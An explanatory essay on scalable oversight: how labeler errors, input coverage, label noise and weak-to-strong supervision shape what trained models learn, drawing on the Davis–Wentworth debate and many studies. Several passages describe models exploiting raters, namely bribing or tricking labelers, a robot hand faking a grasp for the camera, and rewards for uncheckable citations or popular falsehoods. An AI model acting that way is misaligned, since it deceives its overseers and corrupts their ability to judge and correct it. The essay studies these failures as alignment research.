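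Better labelers would have made no difference in these experiments. The rewards were already correct, and experts who deliberated over every episode would have assigned the same ones. Doomimir objects even to the word "misgeneralization", on the grounds that "[t]he goals you wanted aren't a property of the training data itself." On this view, the CoinRun agent made no mistake about its data, because the coin was a goal only for the people watching.

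### Predicting the labeler or judging the input

In training, the labeler's answer also matches the right answer. Whenever a lawyer labels contracts correctly, "faulty" and "the lawyer will write 'faulty'" describe the same contracts. Paul Christiano examined this ambiguity in his 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization*, and Davis summarises the essay in the comments under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*.

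The essay describes two hypothetical systems that label videos. One predicts the label a person would assign. The other connects videos with descriptions directly, in roughly the way a human brain does. Both give the same labels to ordinary videos of apples, but they can differ on a video of a written message that offers the viewer $100 for classifying it as an apple. A person might take the money, so the first system may well answer "apple". The second would label the video as text on a screen.

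The bribe can stand for anything that influences the labeler without changing the right answer, including threats and tricks. Such videos matter most when someone uses the system to search a huge number of videos for the one it rates most apple-like, because the search will return a bribe or trick if it scores higher than the fruit.

Christiano describes the system that predicts labels as reasoning *about* the human, and the other system as reasoning *with* a model like the one in the human's head. He expected the outcome to depend on the kind of simplicity that training favors. A search for short computer programs would tend to find the first system, and a search for small circuits would tend to find the second. A possible explanation is that a short program can run for any length of time, so it could describe a person compactly and then compute what that person does through many steps.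 A small circuit can do only a limited amount of computation, and simulating someone who looks at an apple takes more computation than looking at the apple.

The two systems fit the labels equally well if the labels are right. If the labeler makes predictable mistakes, the system that predicts the labeler fits better, so training is more likely to produce it.

### Davis and Wentworth on current training

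In the comments from early 2024, Davis argued with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about which of the two comes from current methods. Davis wrote as Simplicia, the dialogue's optimist. Wentworth took over the role of Doomimir, warning that he was speaking in character and would not necessarily endorse every line.

Davis thought this was an empirical question that no argument about perfect learners could settle. He granted that searching all possible programs for the one that gets the most reward would find a program whose only goal is to seize the reward button. But real training starts from a pretrained model, adjusts it in small steps and stops early, and these details might matter a great deal. It seemed to him that the systems of the time reasoned with human concepts rather than about human raters.

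Wentworth answered that people understand the idea of the bribe at once, so a learner with anything like a human sense of simplicity will too. He added that a learner doesn't have to form a complete model of the rater first, because it can learn the rater's predictable errors one at a time. His example was a simulated robot hand in a 2017 experiment, which was trained on people's judgments of video clips. It learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball.

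The robot hand shows that training can exploit a labeler. But the people in that experiment approved of failed grasps, so their labels were wrong. For an agent that had trouble grasping, "look as if you are holding the ball" earned more approval than "hold the ball" would have. The experiment is weak evidence about what happens when the labels are right and both rules fit them equally well. Davis raised a different objection, that the hand had learned by reinforcement from scratch, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the language model with a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved from those it started with. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could explain bribery because people write about it, and being able to explain bribery is different from trying to maximise reward.

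Wentworth thought pretraining made matters worse, if anything, because a model that has read the internet already knows how people can be fooled, so the exploit is simpler for it to learn. He added that nobody had derived any safety conclusion from a limit on KL divergence. Another commenter said that the KL penalty mainly discourages outputs that the starting model would almost never produce, and that ordinary web text contains plenty of threats and promises.

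Pretraining teaches a model about raters, which makes them easier to predict. It also gives the model concepts such as "apple" and "faulty contract", which make the input easier to judge, so both sides have a point. The model's behavior depends on which of these abilities fine-tuning connects to the output, and neither side had a way to compute that.

Davis then asked why GPT-4 never threatened or bribed its raters, if it was clever enough to think of doing so. Wentworth replied that threats and promises work badly when the rater knows the system cannot carry them out, while tricks work better and are harder to notice. For example, raters may reward a widespread falsehood that the model has the information to correct, or a detailed citation that nobody has time to look up. He also gave little weight to an experiment Davis cited, in which people's preference for a model's summaries first rose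 and then fell as the KL penalty weakened. The experiment judged the summaries by human preference, so it could not reveal errors that the humans shared.

Wentworth proposed a test in which a weaker model writes the labels, so that researchers can compare the resulting model with a better standard than the labels it trained on. OpenAI had done this in its work on weak-to-strong generalization. In the same discussion, a commenter who sided with Wentworth made a rough estimate from the published charts for language tasks. The weak model was right in about 60% of cases, and the strong model disagreed with it in 10% of those, or 6% of all cases. The weak model was wrong in the other 40%, and the strong model repeated its mistake in about 70% of those, or 28% of all cases. By this estimate, copied mistakes accounted for 28 of the strong model's 34 percentage points of error.

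But two models can make the same mistake because the question is hard. As another commenter pointed out, a strong model trained on correct labels would therefore share some of the weak model's errors without copying them. The share of copied errors must be smaller than 28 points, though those charts do not show how much smaller. The estimate still makes it likely that a strong model learns some of its labeler's errors, but it cannot show what the model would do in a case involving a bribe if all its labels had been correct.

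### What "as the labeler would have" requires

Suppose a careful lawyer and a hurried one give the same labels to all 2,000 short contracts but would disagree about a new, very long one. Write *g*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) for their answers on this new contract *x*. By the screening-off argument, each possible model is as likely with one lawyer's labels as with the other's. Any one model can agree with at most one of the lawyers on *x*, and therefore

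Pr[*M*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)] + Pr[*M*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)] ≤ 1

If 90% of training runs produce a model that gives the careful lawyer's answer, at most 10% produce one that gives the hurried lawyer's answer. These figures hold even if the hurried lawyer did all the labeling, because how a labeler would have answered an unlabeled input has no direct influence on the model.

The labels alone therefore do not imply that the model will act as its labeler would have. That conclusion also assumes that the learner's prior favours the labeler's rule over the other rules that fit the labels. This may well be true in some cases. A model pretrained on human writing probably finds the rules that people follow easier to learn than most others, and the success with modular arithmetic shows that a prior can single out one rule among a vast number. But evidence for this assumption has to come from studying the learner.

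A developer may not want the model to act as the labeler would have. On the bribe video, such a model outputs "apple". Here the developer hopes the model will differ from the labeler, which again requires support from the learner's prior.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a proposal based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, aims to avoid relying on the model to extrapolate. It would use machine learning only on inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, and have the model imitate how people apply what they know to new cases. In a simple version, people study what is known about short contracts, use it to label a random sample of long contracts, and train a model on that sample to handle the rest. The model thus learns the people's way of generalising from ordinary labels. The paper describes the approach as a research proposal more than an algorithm, with serious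 open questions. Even the simple version needs people who can give useful answers about contracts several thousand pages long.

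## Which inputs a stronger labeler can answer

One way to depend less on the learner's prior is to have people label the kinds of input the model will receive in use. In a forum comment, jon crescent takes such labeling to be the aim of "learning the prior". But people can only label inputs they are able to judge.

*Input coverage* is the range of inputs for which a labeling procedure supplies usable labels. Suppose a developer sends a lawyer a pile of contracts, and one of them has 3,000 pages. If she returns it without a label, the model never trains on it. If she guesses by tossing a coin, contracts like this one push the model towards "yes" about as often as towards "no", and the model learns only to be unsure about them. If she guesses by habit, for instance by assuming that long contracts from large firms are usually fine, the model can learn the habit. A lawyer with AI help can judge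 some of these contracts, so more of them enter the dataset with informative labels. Iterated amplification depends heavily on input coverage because the helpers have to answer a wide range of subquestions.

A labeler who doesn't know the correct answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes collecting labels of this kind, called *complementary labels*, from experts who each cover only part of a field. For example, a tax lawyer might not know which section of a contract is faulty but be sure that it isn't the tax section. If four answers are equally likely, ruling out one provides 0.42 bits of information, while identifying the correct one provides 2 bits.

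Better oversight and a wider range of training inputs, which Shah and colleagues treat as separate remedies, depend on each other in practice. A developer who has identified a risky kind of input still needs someone who can label it.

### Errors on inputs outside the training data

Let *u*(*x*) be how often an input *x* occurs when people use the model, *t*(*x*) how often it occurs in training, and *e*(*x*) the probability that the model gets it wrong. The error rate in use is the sum of *u*(*x*)*e*(*x*) over all inputs, which splits into two parts:

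Σ *t*(*x*) × [*u*(*x*)/*t*(*x*)] × *e*(*x*), over inputs with *t*(*x*) > 0

\+ Σ *u*(*x*)*e*(*x*), over inputs with *t*(*x*) = 0

A developer can estimate the upper line from labeled data and train to reduce it. If long contracts make up 10% of the training set but 30% of the contracts in use, the developer weights each long contract by 3 and each short one by 7/9. This doesn't work for the lower line, because there are no examples to weight. What the model does there depends on how it generalises from the other inputs.

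For example, suppose that an unaided labeler and an aided one can both answer 60% of users' questions, only the aided one can answer another 30%, and neither can answer the last 10%. A model trained on the unaided labels errs on 5% of the questions its labeler could answer and on 30% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. If training on the aided labels reduces the error rate to 10% on the questions only the aided labeler can answer, the overall rate falls to 3% + 3% + 3% = 9%, even if the two labelers never disagree.

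Training on new inputs can also change how the model handles the old ones, because it uses the same weights for both. In the earlier example with two numbers per contract, any weights *w*₁ for bad clauses and *w*₂ for length fitted the labels if they added up to 1. Suppose the aided lawyer also labels a short contract as faulty, and her unaided colleague left that contract out because its bad clause was too subtle for him. The weights must now also satisfy *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 1, so *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0. Because of this one additional label, length has no effect on the model's output, even though the lawyers agreed on every contract they both labeled.

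All of these effects come from differences between the datasets, so the screening-off argument still stands.

### Four training runs for 10,000 questions

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions. The unaided labeler answers 6,000 of them, and the aided labeler answers the same 6,000 plus 3,000 more. They agree on 5,700 of the shared questions. Switching from unaided to aided labels therefore adds 3,000 questions to the dataset and replaces 300 labels.

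Comparing a model trained on one dataset with a model trained on the other measures the combined effect. Separating the two changes takes four training runs, one for each combination. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Training questions | Unaided labels on the shared 6,000 | Aided labels on the shared 6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shared 6,000 only | 82% | 84% |
| The shared 6,000 plus 3,000 new ones with aided labels | 88% | 91% |

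The total gain is 9 points. The new questions add 6 points if the shared questions keep their unaided labels and 7 if they have aided ones. The replaced labels add 2 points without the new questions and 3 with them. Together, the two changes add 1 point more than the sum of their separate gains, and there is no unique way to divide that point between them. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made gives 6.5 points to the new questions and 2.5 to the replaced labels.

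The division also depends on what the unaided labeler does when stuck. If he guesses "yes" or "no" at random on the 3,000 harder questions instead of skipping them, about 1,500 of his guesses will differ from the aided labels. Both datasets then contain the same 9,000 questions and differ only in about 1,800 replaced labels. Guessing doesn't change which questions he is able to answer, so a fair count would treat a pure guess as a missing label.

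The dataset with 9,000 questions is also 50% larger, and more data usually helps regardless of what it contains. To control for this, the developer could train on 4,000 of the shared questions and 2,000 of the new ones, and compare the result with training on all 6,000 shared questions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) controls for size in a similar way. Its labeler is partly a program that checks mathematical answers by fixed rules and cannot reliably check answers with flexible formats. One model trains on 2,000 problems that the program can check, another on 2,000 that it has trouble with, and a third on 1,000 of each.

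Each combination also needs several random seeds, and the developer needs a test set with reliable answers to questions that the unaided labeler could not answer. Researchers usually build this test set from questions with known answers, treating the labels for the hard ones as unavailable.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

If a model trained only on easy questions does as well on hard ones as a model trained on hard ones, then a labeler who can answer the hard ones adds little. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this with a quantity they call the Supervision Gap Recovered:

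(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or none. If a model gets 50% with no training examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, training on easy questions recovers 80% of the 10-point gap. Training on hard questions would have added the remaining 20%.

Hase and colleagues used school science questions, high-school and college science and mathematics questions, general-knowledge questions that require combining facts, and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without changing its weights. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100%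 of the gap, averaged over five random selections of examples. Light fine-tuning on 160 examples gave results in the same range, except on the arithmetic problems, where transfer was weaker.

Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with third-grade questions still recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think that the examples mostly elicit knowledge the model already has from pretraining. If so, the result depends on the model having learned the hard answers in pretraining. Some test questions may also have been in the pretraining text, which would make coverage look less useful than it is. The experiments also cannot include questions that people can't reliably answer however hard they try, such as unsolved scientific problems, because nobody could grade the results.

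Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics with five levels of difficulty, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy. They fine-tuned Llemma, a mathematics language model, on worked solutions. The larger version solved 35.4% of a 500-problem test after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on the easy ones. The test includes easy problems, so these scores don't measure performance on hard ones separately. For the smaller version, training on all levels gave 51.7% on easy problems and 13.7% on hard ones, while training on easy solutions alone gave 44.1% and 14.9%. Adding the hard solutions therefore improved results on easy problems but made no measurable difference on hard ones, where the two scores differ by about three problems.

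Sun and colleagues also trained a second model, the evaluator, to judge solutions, again using only easy problems. The evaluator can then score attempts at hard problems, so it can label a wider range of problems than the people who trained it. When the evaluator supplied rewards on problems of all levels, the smaller model reached 34.0% on the full test, slightly above an earlier model trained with supervision at every level. Most of that gain again came on easy problems, since accuracy on hard ones rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. The evaluator was more useful for choosing among many attempts. In a programming experiment, the larger model fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt and 10.7% when the evaluator picked the best of 16, although the evaluator had been trained only on introductory problems.

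These models are old now, and later results are less favourable to training on easy data. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's difficulty from how thousands of language models had answered it. They fitted a formula from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

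Training on one difficulty group helped most on groups of neighbouring difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than before training. On one broad benchmark of professional and academic questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring easy groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range.

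The results conflict partly because the two studies define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that measures based on human difficulty mostly had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. But input coverage depends on which questions are hard for the *labeler*. When the labeler is a person, the human measures that Hase and colleagues used are more relevant, even though the difficulty groups of Kordi and colleagues are finer. Hase and colleagues also started mainly from a model without instruction training, while Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, which probably left less for fine-tuning to add. On the school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on any one difficulty group produced almost no gain on any other, which missing coverage is unlikely to explain.

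The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training Qwen models on 802 easier planning problems. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved their results on harder problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best overall. But when the test presented the same procedures in a different form, the gain was close to zero or negative. A labeler who can handle more forms of a problem may therefore be more useful than one who can handle harder problems in the same form.

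Reinforcement learning also limits how much coverage can help. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) addresses problems so hard that every attempt by the learner fails. All the rewards are then zero, so the learner gains nothing from the problem even if the labeler can grade every attempt perfectly. A learner that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of a success in 16 tries. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrites such problems in simpler forms and raises the difficulty as the learner improves. A reference answer would avoid this limitation, but the labeler would have to be able to produce the solution, not just recognise one.

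### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A stronger labeler usually costs more, so a developer with a fixed budget gets fewer labels. The aided labeler in the example can answer 9,000 questions, but if each aided answer costs ten times as much as an unaided one, a budget that pays for 6,000 unaided answers pays for only 600 aided ones.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this tradeoff on tasks with two possible answers. They priced correct labels at $1 each and weak labels at $0.10, in an imaginary currency. The weak labels came from a small language model, as in weak-to-strong experiments. The learner, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones.

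With $65, the best plan was to buy only weak labels, which gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best plan was to spend about half the money on weak labels, which made up about nine in ten of the labels, and accuracy rose to 77%. Using the partly trained model's uncertainty to choose which questions got correct labels raised accuracy to 79%, but this difference is within the variation between runs. With $1,025, only three in ten labels were weak in the best plan, and accuracy was 82%. With $4,097, the best plan used no weak labels and reached 87%.

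Both kinds of label covered the same sort of question, so these results are about the number and accuracy of labels, not about reaching new kinds of input. They do suggest that the developer with 10,000 questions should use both labelers, probably by keeping the cheap answers to the 6,000 questions and spending the rest of the money on aided answers to questions the unaided labeler skipped.

Hase and colleagues also compared labels for easy questions with labels for hard ones. When hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same amount on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In one set of experiments with science questions, easy labels also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A labeler who answers hard questions badly can therefore leave the developer with a worse model than one who skips them.

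Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 correct labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed. Mallen and Belrose caution that other features of that model or service could explain its result. They also note that their tasks are well represented in pretraining and have only two answers, so results may differ for long written answers.

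### New inputs compared with corrected labels

A stronger labeler may improve a model mainly by answering questions that a weaker one cannot. Two competent labelers will mostly agree on questions they can both answer. In the example, they disagree on 300 questions, while the aided labeler adds answers to 3,000 more.

But these counts don't measure how much either change improves the model. A rough estimate of the improvement is the share of questions affected times the drop in the model's error rate on them. The 3,000 new questions are 30% of the total. If labeling them lowers the error rate on them from 30% to 10%, as assumed above, the overall error rate falls by 6 percentage points. The 300 corrected labels are 3% of the total. If they all concern one kind of misleading question, and correcting them lowers the error rate on those questions from 90% to 10%, the overall error rate falls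 by 2.4 points.

With strong easy-to-hard transfer, the corrections instead gain more than labeling the harder questions. If the model gets only 12% of the harder questions wrong without any labels for them, labeling them gains 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, a quarter of the gain from the corrections. The results of Hase and colleagues make such transfer plausible where the model already encodes the answers, and those of Kordi and colleagues make it doubtful where the gap in difficulty is large. A developer could check by labeling a few hundred of the harder questions, even if those labels are expensive, and measuring how well the current model answers them.

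The argument for coverage also assumes that labelers know what they cannot judge. The unaided labeler agrees with the aided one on 95% of shared questions partly because he skipped the questions he found doubtful. People are not always so careful. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have or are studying for physics doctorates can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Two people with that error rate who answer four-option questions independently would agree on only about 41% of them, if their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Most of their disagreements would appear as shared questions with different labels, even though these are the kind of questions that wider coverage is meant to reach.

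In the worst case, the labeler skips nothing and is confidently wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety research contains many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is judging what a laboratory test implies about an AI system's behavior in the world. An unaided researcher can answer every such question, so coverage looks complete when measured by the number of labeled inputs. Training on those answers rewards whatever looks right to the researcher, and the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help.

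According to Bowkis and colleagues, the two alternatives are to train on easier tasks and rely on generalization, or to improve the labels with methods such as debate. They rely more on argument and historical examples than on experiments. The four training runs would be uninformative on such tasks, because nobody has a trustworthy answer key to test the models against. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing methods for improving labels work when the task is to combine pieces of evidence that share an assumption. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would therefore miss the flaw, the chance is at least one in twenty. A labeler who overlooks the shared assumption will call the system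 safe, and AI help that breaks the question into ten separate tests may make the assumption harder to notice.

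## Random and inconsistent errors in labels

Two ways of assigning labelers can produce the same number of errors but very different training data. Suppose each contract contains one of ten equally common kinds of clause, and a firm has ten lawyers, each of whom always mislabels a different kind. If one lawyer labels all 2,000 contracts, 200 labels are wrong, all on the same kind of clause. If the firm gives each contract to a lawyer picked at random, about 200 labels are still wrong, but they are spread across the ten kinds, with about 20 on each.

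Both datasets are 90% accurate. A model that fits the single lawyer's labels will misjudge the kind of clause that the lawyer mislabeled when it appears in new contracts. In the pooled dataset, nine in ten labels are right for every kind of clause, so a model that follows the majority will be right about all of them. A difference between the models is consistent with the screening-off argument because the labels differ, as they do in the other comparisons in this section. A developer who knew only the two error rates would expect no difference between the models.

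### How random errors average out

Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from a training set that has, for every correct label, another 20 labels picked uniformly at random from the ten digits. On average, each digit gets 2 of those 20, so images of a 4 are labeled 4 in 3 cases out of 21 and labeled as each wrong digit in 2 out of 21. Only 14% of the labels are right, but the right label is still the most common one.

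With the logarithmic loss, the average gradient on the network's score for a digit is the probability the network assigns to that digit minus the digit's share of the labels. If the network starts by giving every digit a probability of 10%, the gradient with correct labels only is −0.9 for the right digit and 0.1 for each wrong one. With the random labels mixed in, the gradient is 0.1 − 3/21 = −0.043 for the right digit and 0.1 − 2/21 = 0.0048 for each wrong one. These are exactly 1/21 of the earlier values, so the first step goes in the same direction but is shorter.

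Random errors cancel reliably only with a lot of data. Among 21 labels for similar images, the right digit appears on average one more time than any particular wrong digit, but the standard deviation of that lead is about 2.2, so a wrong digit is often ahead by chance. Among 2,100 labels, the average lead is 100 and the standard deviation is about 22. Because the lead grows in proportion to the number of labels and its standard deviation only with the square root, the number of correct labels needed should rise roughly in proportion to the number of random labels per correct one.

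Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that a network needs more correct labels when more random ones are mixed in. To reach 90% accuracy on handwritten digits, their network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. With the full training set, a network still reached 91% with 100 random labels for each correct one. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 11 labels in every 101 were right. A simpler model, with no hidden layers, fell to 40%.

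These experiments added random labels and kept all the correct ones, but a careless labeler usually replaces correct labels with wrong ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding random ones, and that correct labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones.

### Noise that favors one wrong answer

In another test, Rolnick and colleagues kept 20 noisy labels per correct one but made some wrong digits more common than others, such as those a network most easily confuses with the right digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level with uniform noise until the most common wrong digit appeared about as often as the right one.

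The experiment tested predictable labeling errors only up to the point where the two digits were tied, so it doesn't show that networks can resist such errors in general. At a tie, the labels don't favor either digit, and a network that chooses between them will be right only half the time on average. Beyond the tie, the loss would favor the wrong digit. The single lawyer's blind spot is well beyond that point, because all the labels for that kind of clause are wrong.

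The accuracy figures also count only the network's top answer. If 30% of the 1s in a dataset are labeled 7, a well-fitted network assigns 7 a probability of about 30% when shown a 1, but the test counts its answer as correct because 1 is still the top answer. Language models often sample their answers from their probabilities, so a language model with the same probabilities would give the wrong answer about 30% of the time. The experiment does show that even a consistent error can have little effect on the top answer if it stays in the minority, which is encouraging for developers who pool labelers with different blind spots.

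### Soft labels and sampled hard labels

Suppose a panel of ten lawyers votes 7 to 3 that a contract is sound. The developer could record the label as 0.7, a *soft label*, or pick one lawyer at random and record that vote as 1 or 0, a *sampled hard label*. The average gradient is the same either way. But a single hard label gives much less information about the panel's vote. A developer would need about 84 of them to estimate the 0.7 with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

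*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this loss of information is especially harmful for some learners. In the paper's setting, each input is a list of *d* numbers, and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of the numbers. The target is *sparse*, meaning only *s* of the *d* weights are nonzero. For example, a contract might have 1,000 recorded features, of which only 5 affect the verdict.

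With exact soft labels, the learner can convert each probability *p* into *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Every example then gives one linear equation in the weights, so 1,000 independent examples determine all 1,000 weights. With hard labels, the random draws shift the best-fitting weights away from the true ones, even when there are more examples than weights.

How much this matters depends on the learner. A *rotation-invariant* algorithm makes the same predictions if someone rotates all the training and test inputs in the same way. After a rotation, each new coordinate is a mixture of the old features, so such an algorithm cannot favor solutions that use only a few of the original ones. Ordinary gradient descent on the weights is rotation-invariant. With *n* hard labels, its expected loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

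(*d* − 1)/*n*

A small change to the learner avoids this. If each weight is the product of two numbers, *w* = *uv*, and training adjusts *u* and *v*, then the gradient for *u* is proportional to *v* and the other way round. Weights that have started to grow therefore grow faster, while the rest stay near zero. This learner's excess loss is at most of the order of

*s* log *d* / *n*

With 1,000 features, 5 relevant ones and 100,000 labels, the two expressions come to about 0.01 and 0.00035. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so the real ratio need not be 29. It also assumes normally distributed inputs and a very simple model, so it doesn't show how much a large language model would gain from soft labels. But it does show that a labeling procedure with random errors can be nearly harmless for one learner and expensive for another. (Soft labels from a model related to the learner can have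 further effects, which come up later.)

### When a model reproduces the noise

Random errors may not average out if training continues until the model fits every label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image network to sort photographs into animals and objects. They labeled 30% of the cats "object" and left all other labels correct, so only 3% of the labels were wrong. They trained the network until it fit every label. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and made few such mistakes with other animals, although the labels did not identify cats.

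A network that has memorised its training set behaves more like a *nearest-neighbor* rule than one that follows the majority. The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new photograph the label of the most similar one in the training set, so if 30% of the training cats have the wrong label, about 30% of new cats will get the wrong label too. A network that followed the majority would have classified all the cats as animals. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that the nearest-neighbor rule reproduces noise in this way under mild conditions, and they conjecture that other models that fit every label do too. Taking a vote among several neighbors removes the effect.

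In an experiment with ten classes of photographs, each class kept its correct label in 50% of cases, got one wrong label in 20% and got another in 30%. The trained network's answers on new photographs had nearly the same pattern. This effect depends on the network being able to recognise the group that has the errors. When only cats had wrong labels, a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs did not confine its errors to cats. The effect also disappeared when training stopped early, because the network had not yet fitted the wrong labels.

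The digit networks must have averaged their labels, because networks that reproduced the noise would have been right only 14% of the time with 20 random labels per correct one. In most of those experiments, the same image appeared many times with conflicting labels, which no network can fit exactly. For the ten lawyers, whether pooling labels helps could depend on when training stops. A model that follows the majority for each kind of clause makes no errors, but one that memorises all 2,000 labels would probably misjudge about 10% of new contracts, as many as the model trained on one lawyer's labels.

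### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied labelers that are less capable than the learner. They used small language models in place of human labelers and models up to GPT-4 as learners. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a strong model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels. Their measure, the *performance gap recovered*, works like Hase and colleagues' Supervision Gap Recovered. It is 0% if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 100% if it does as well as with correct labels.

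The strong models almost always did better than the models that labeled their data. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labelers, and the largest ones often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the weakest labelers to over 40% when the two models were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the strong models recovered only about 10%, which is discouraging because developers use such predictions as rewards.

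The strong models also learned some of the weak models' mistakes. When the strong model was much larger than the weak one, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they could fit any pattern more easily.

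The earlier rough estimate of copied mistakes from these charts could not separate them from mistakes that both models make because a question is hard. A smaller experiment by Burns and colleagues can. They represented each science question by a long list of numbers taken from inside a language model. The weak labelers were simple classifiers that could use only some of the numbers, while the learner could use all of them and could therefore imitate the labelers perfectly. After training on their labels, the learner was hardly more accurate than the labelers. Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched that of the weak labelers. Trained on these labels, the learner was far more accurate than the labels themselves. The questions, the learner and the label accuracy were the same in both cases, so the different pattern of errors must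 explain the difference.

They also added random flips to the labels of one weak classifier. The learner recovered roughly that classifier's accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence revealing the weak model's answer. The learner could then predict every label, mistakes included, by copying that answer, and it recovered on average 0.2% of the gap instead of around 20%. This matters for human labelers because language models learn from so much human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than their models were at predicting those of small language models, which would make their main results too optimistic.

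Later theoretical work finds similar results in simple models. *What Makes a Strong Model?*, a 2026 analysis of linear regression, finds that a student can filter out random variation in its teacher's errors but is still limited by anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions it identifies, the student does not improve on its teacher at all. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that with plentiful data the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but that training for too long can undo some of the benefit, much as in the OpenAI experiments.

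### Repairing the labels

A developer can also try to correct the labels before training on them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied longer answers, such as database queries and solutions to mathematics problems. Small models wrote the reference answers and judged which of two answers was better. Larger models fine-tuned on these reference answers did better than the small models but much worse than when fine-tuned on correct answers.

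The usual next step is to train the model further on the comparisons, but this brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. When training kept the model close to the fine-tuned version, it could not correct the errors already learned. When the model moved further away, it exploited errors in the comparisons. The same method worked when the comparisons were perfectly reliable.

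Ye and colleagues instead used the comparisons to edit the dataset. The fine-tuned model writes a new answer to each question, the judge compares it with the existing reference answer, and the better one goes into the dataset. A new model is then trained on the revised dataset, and the process repeats. This worked better than training on the comparisons directly, including in a test where people wrote and compared answers under time pressure. Presumably it can remove only mistakes that the model avoids in its new answer and the judge notices.

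Another approach is to estimate how reliable each label is. Suppose a strong model gives a contract an 80% chance of being sound, but a weak labeler calls it faulty. If the labeler mislabels 40% of long contracts, whether sound or faulty, Bayes' rule gives a 73% chance that a long contract is sound. If it mislabels only 5% of short ones, a short contract with the same label has a 17% chance of being sound. A model can then train on these probabilities as soft labels.

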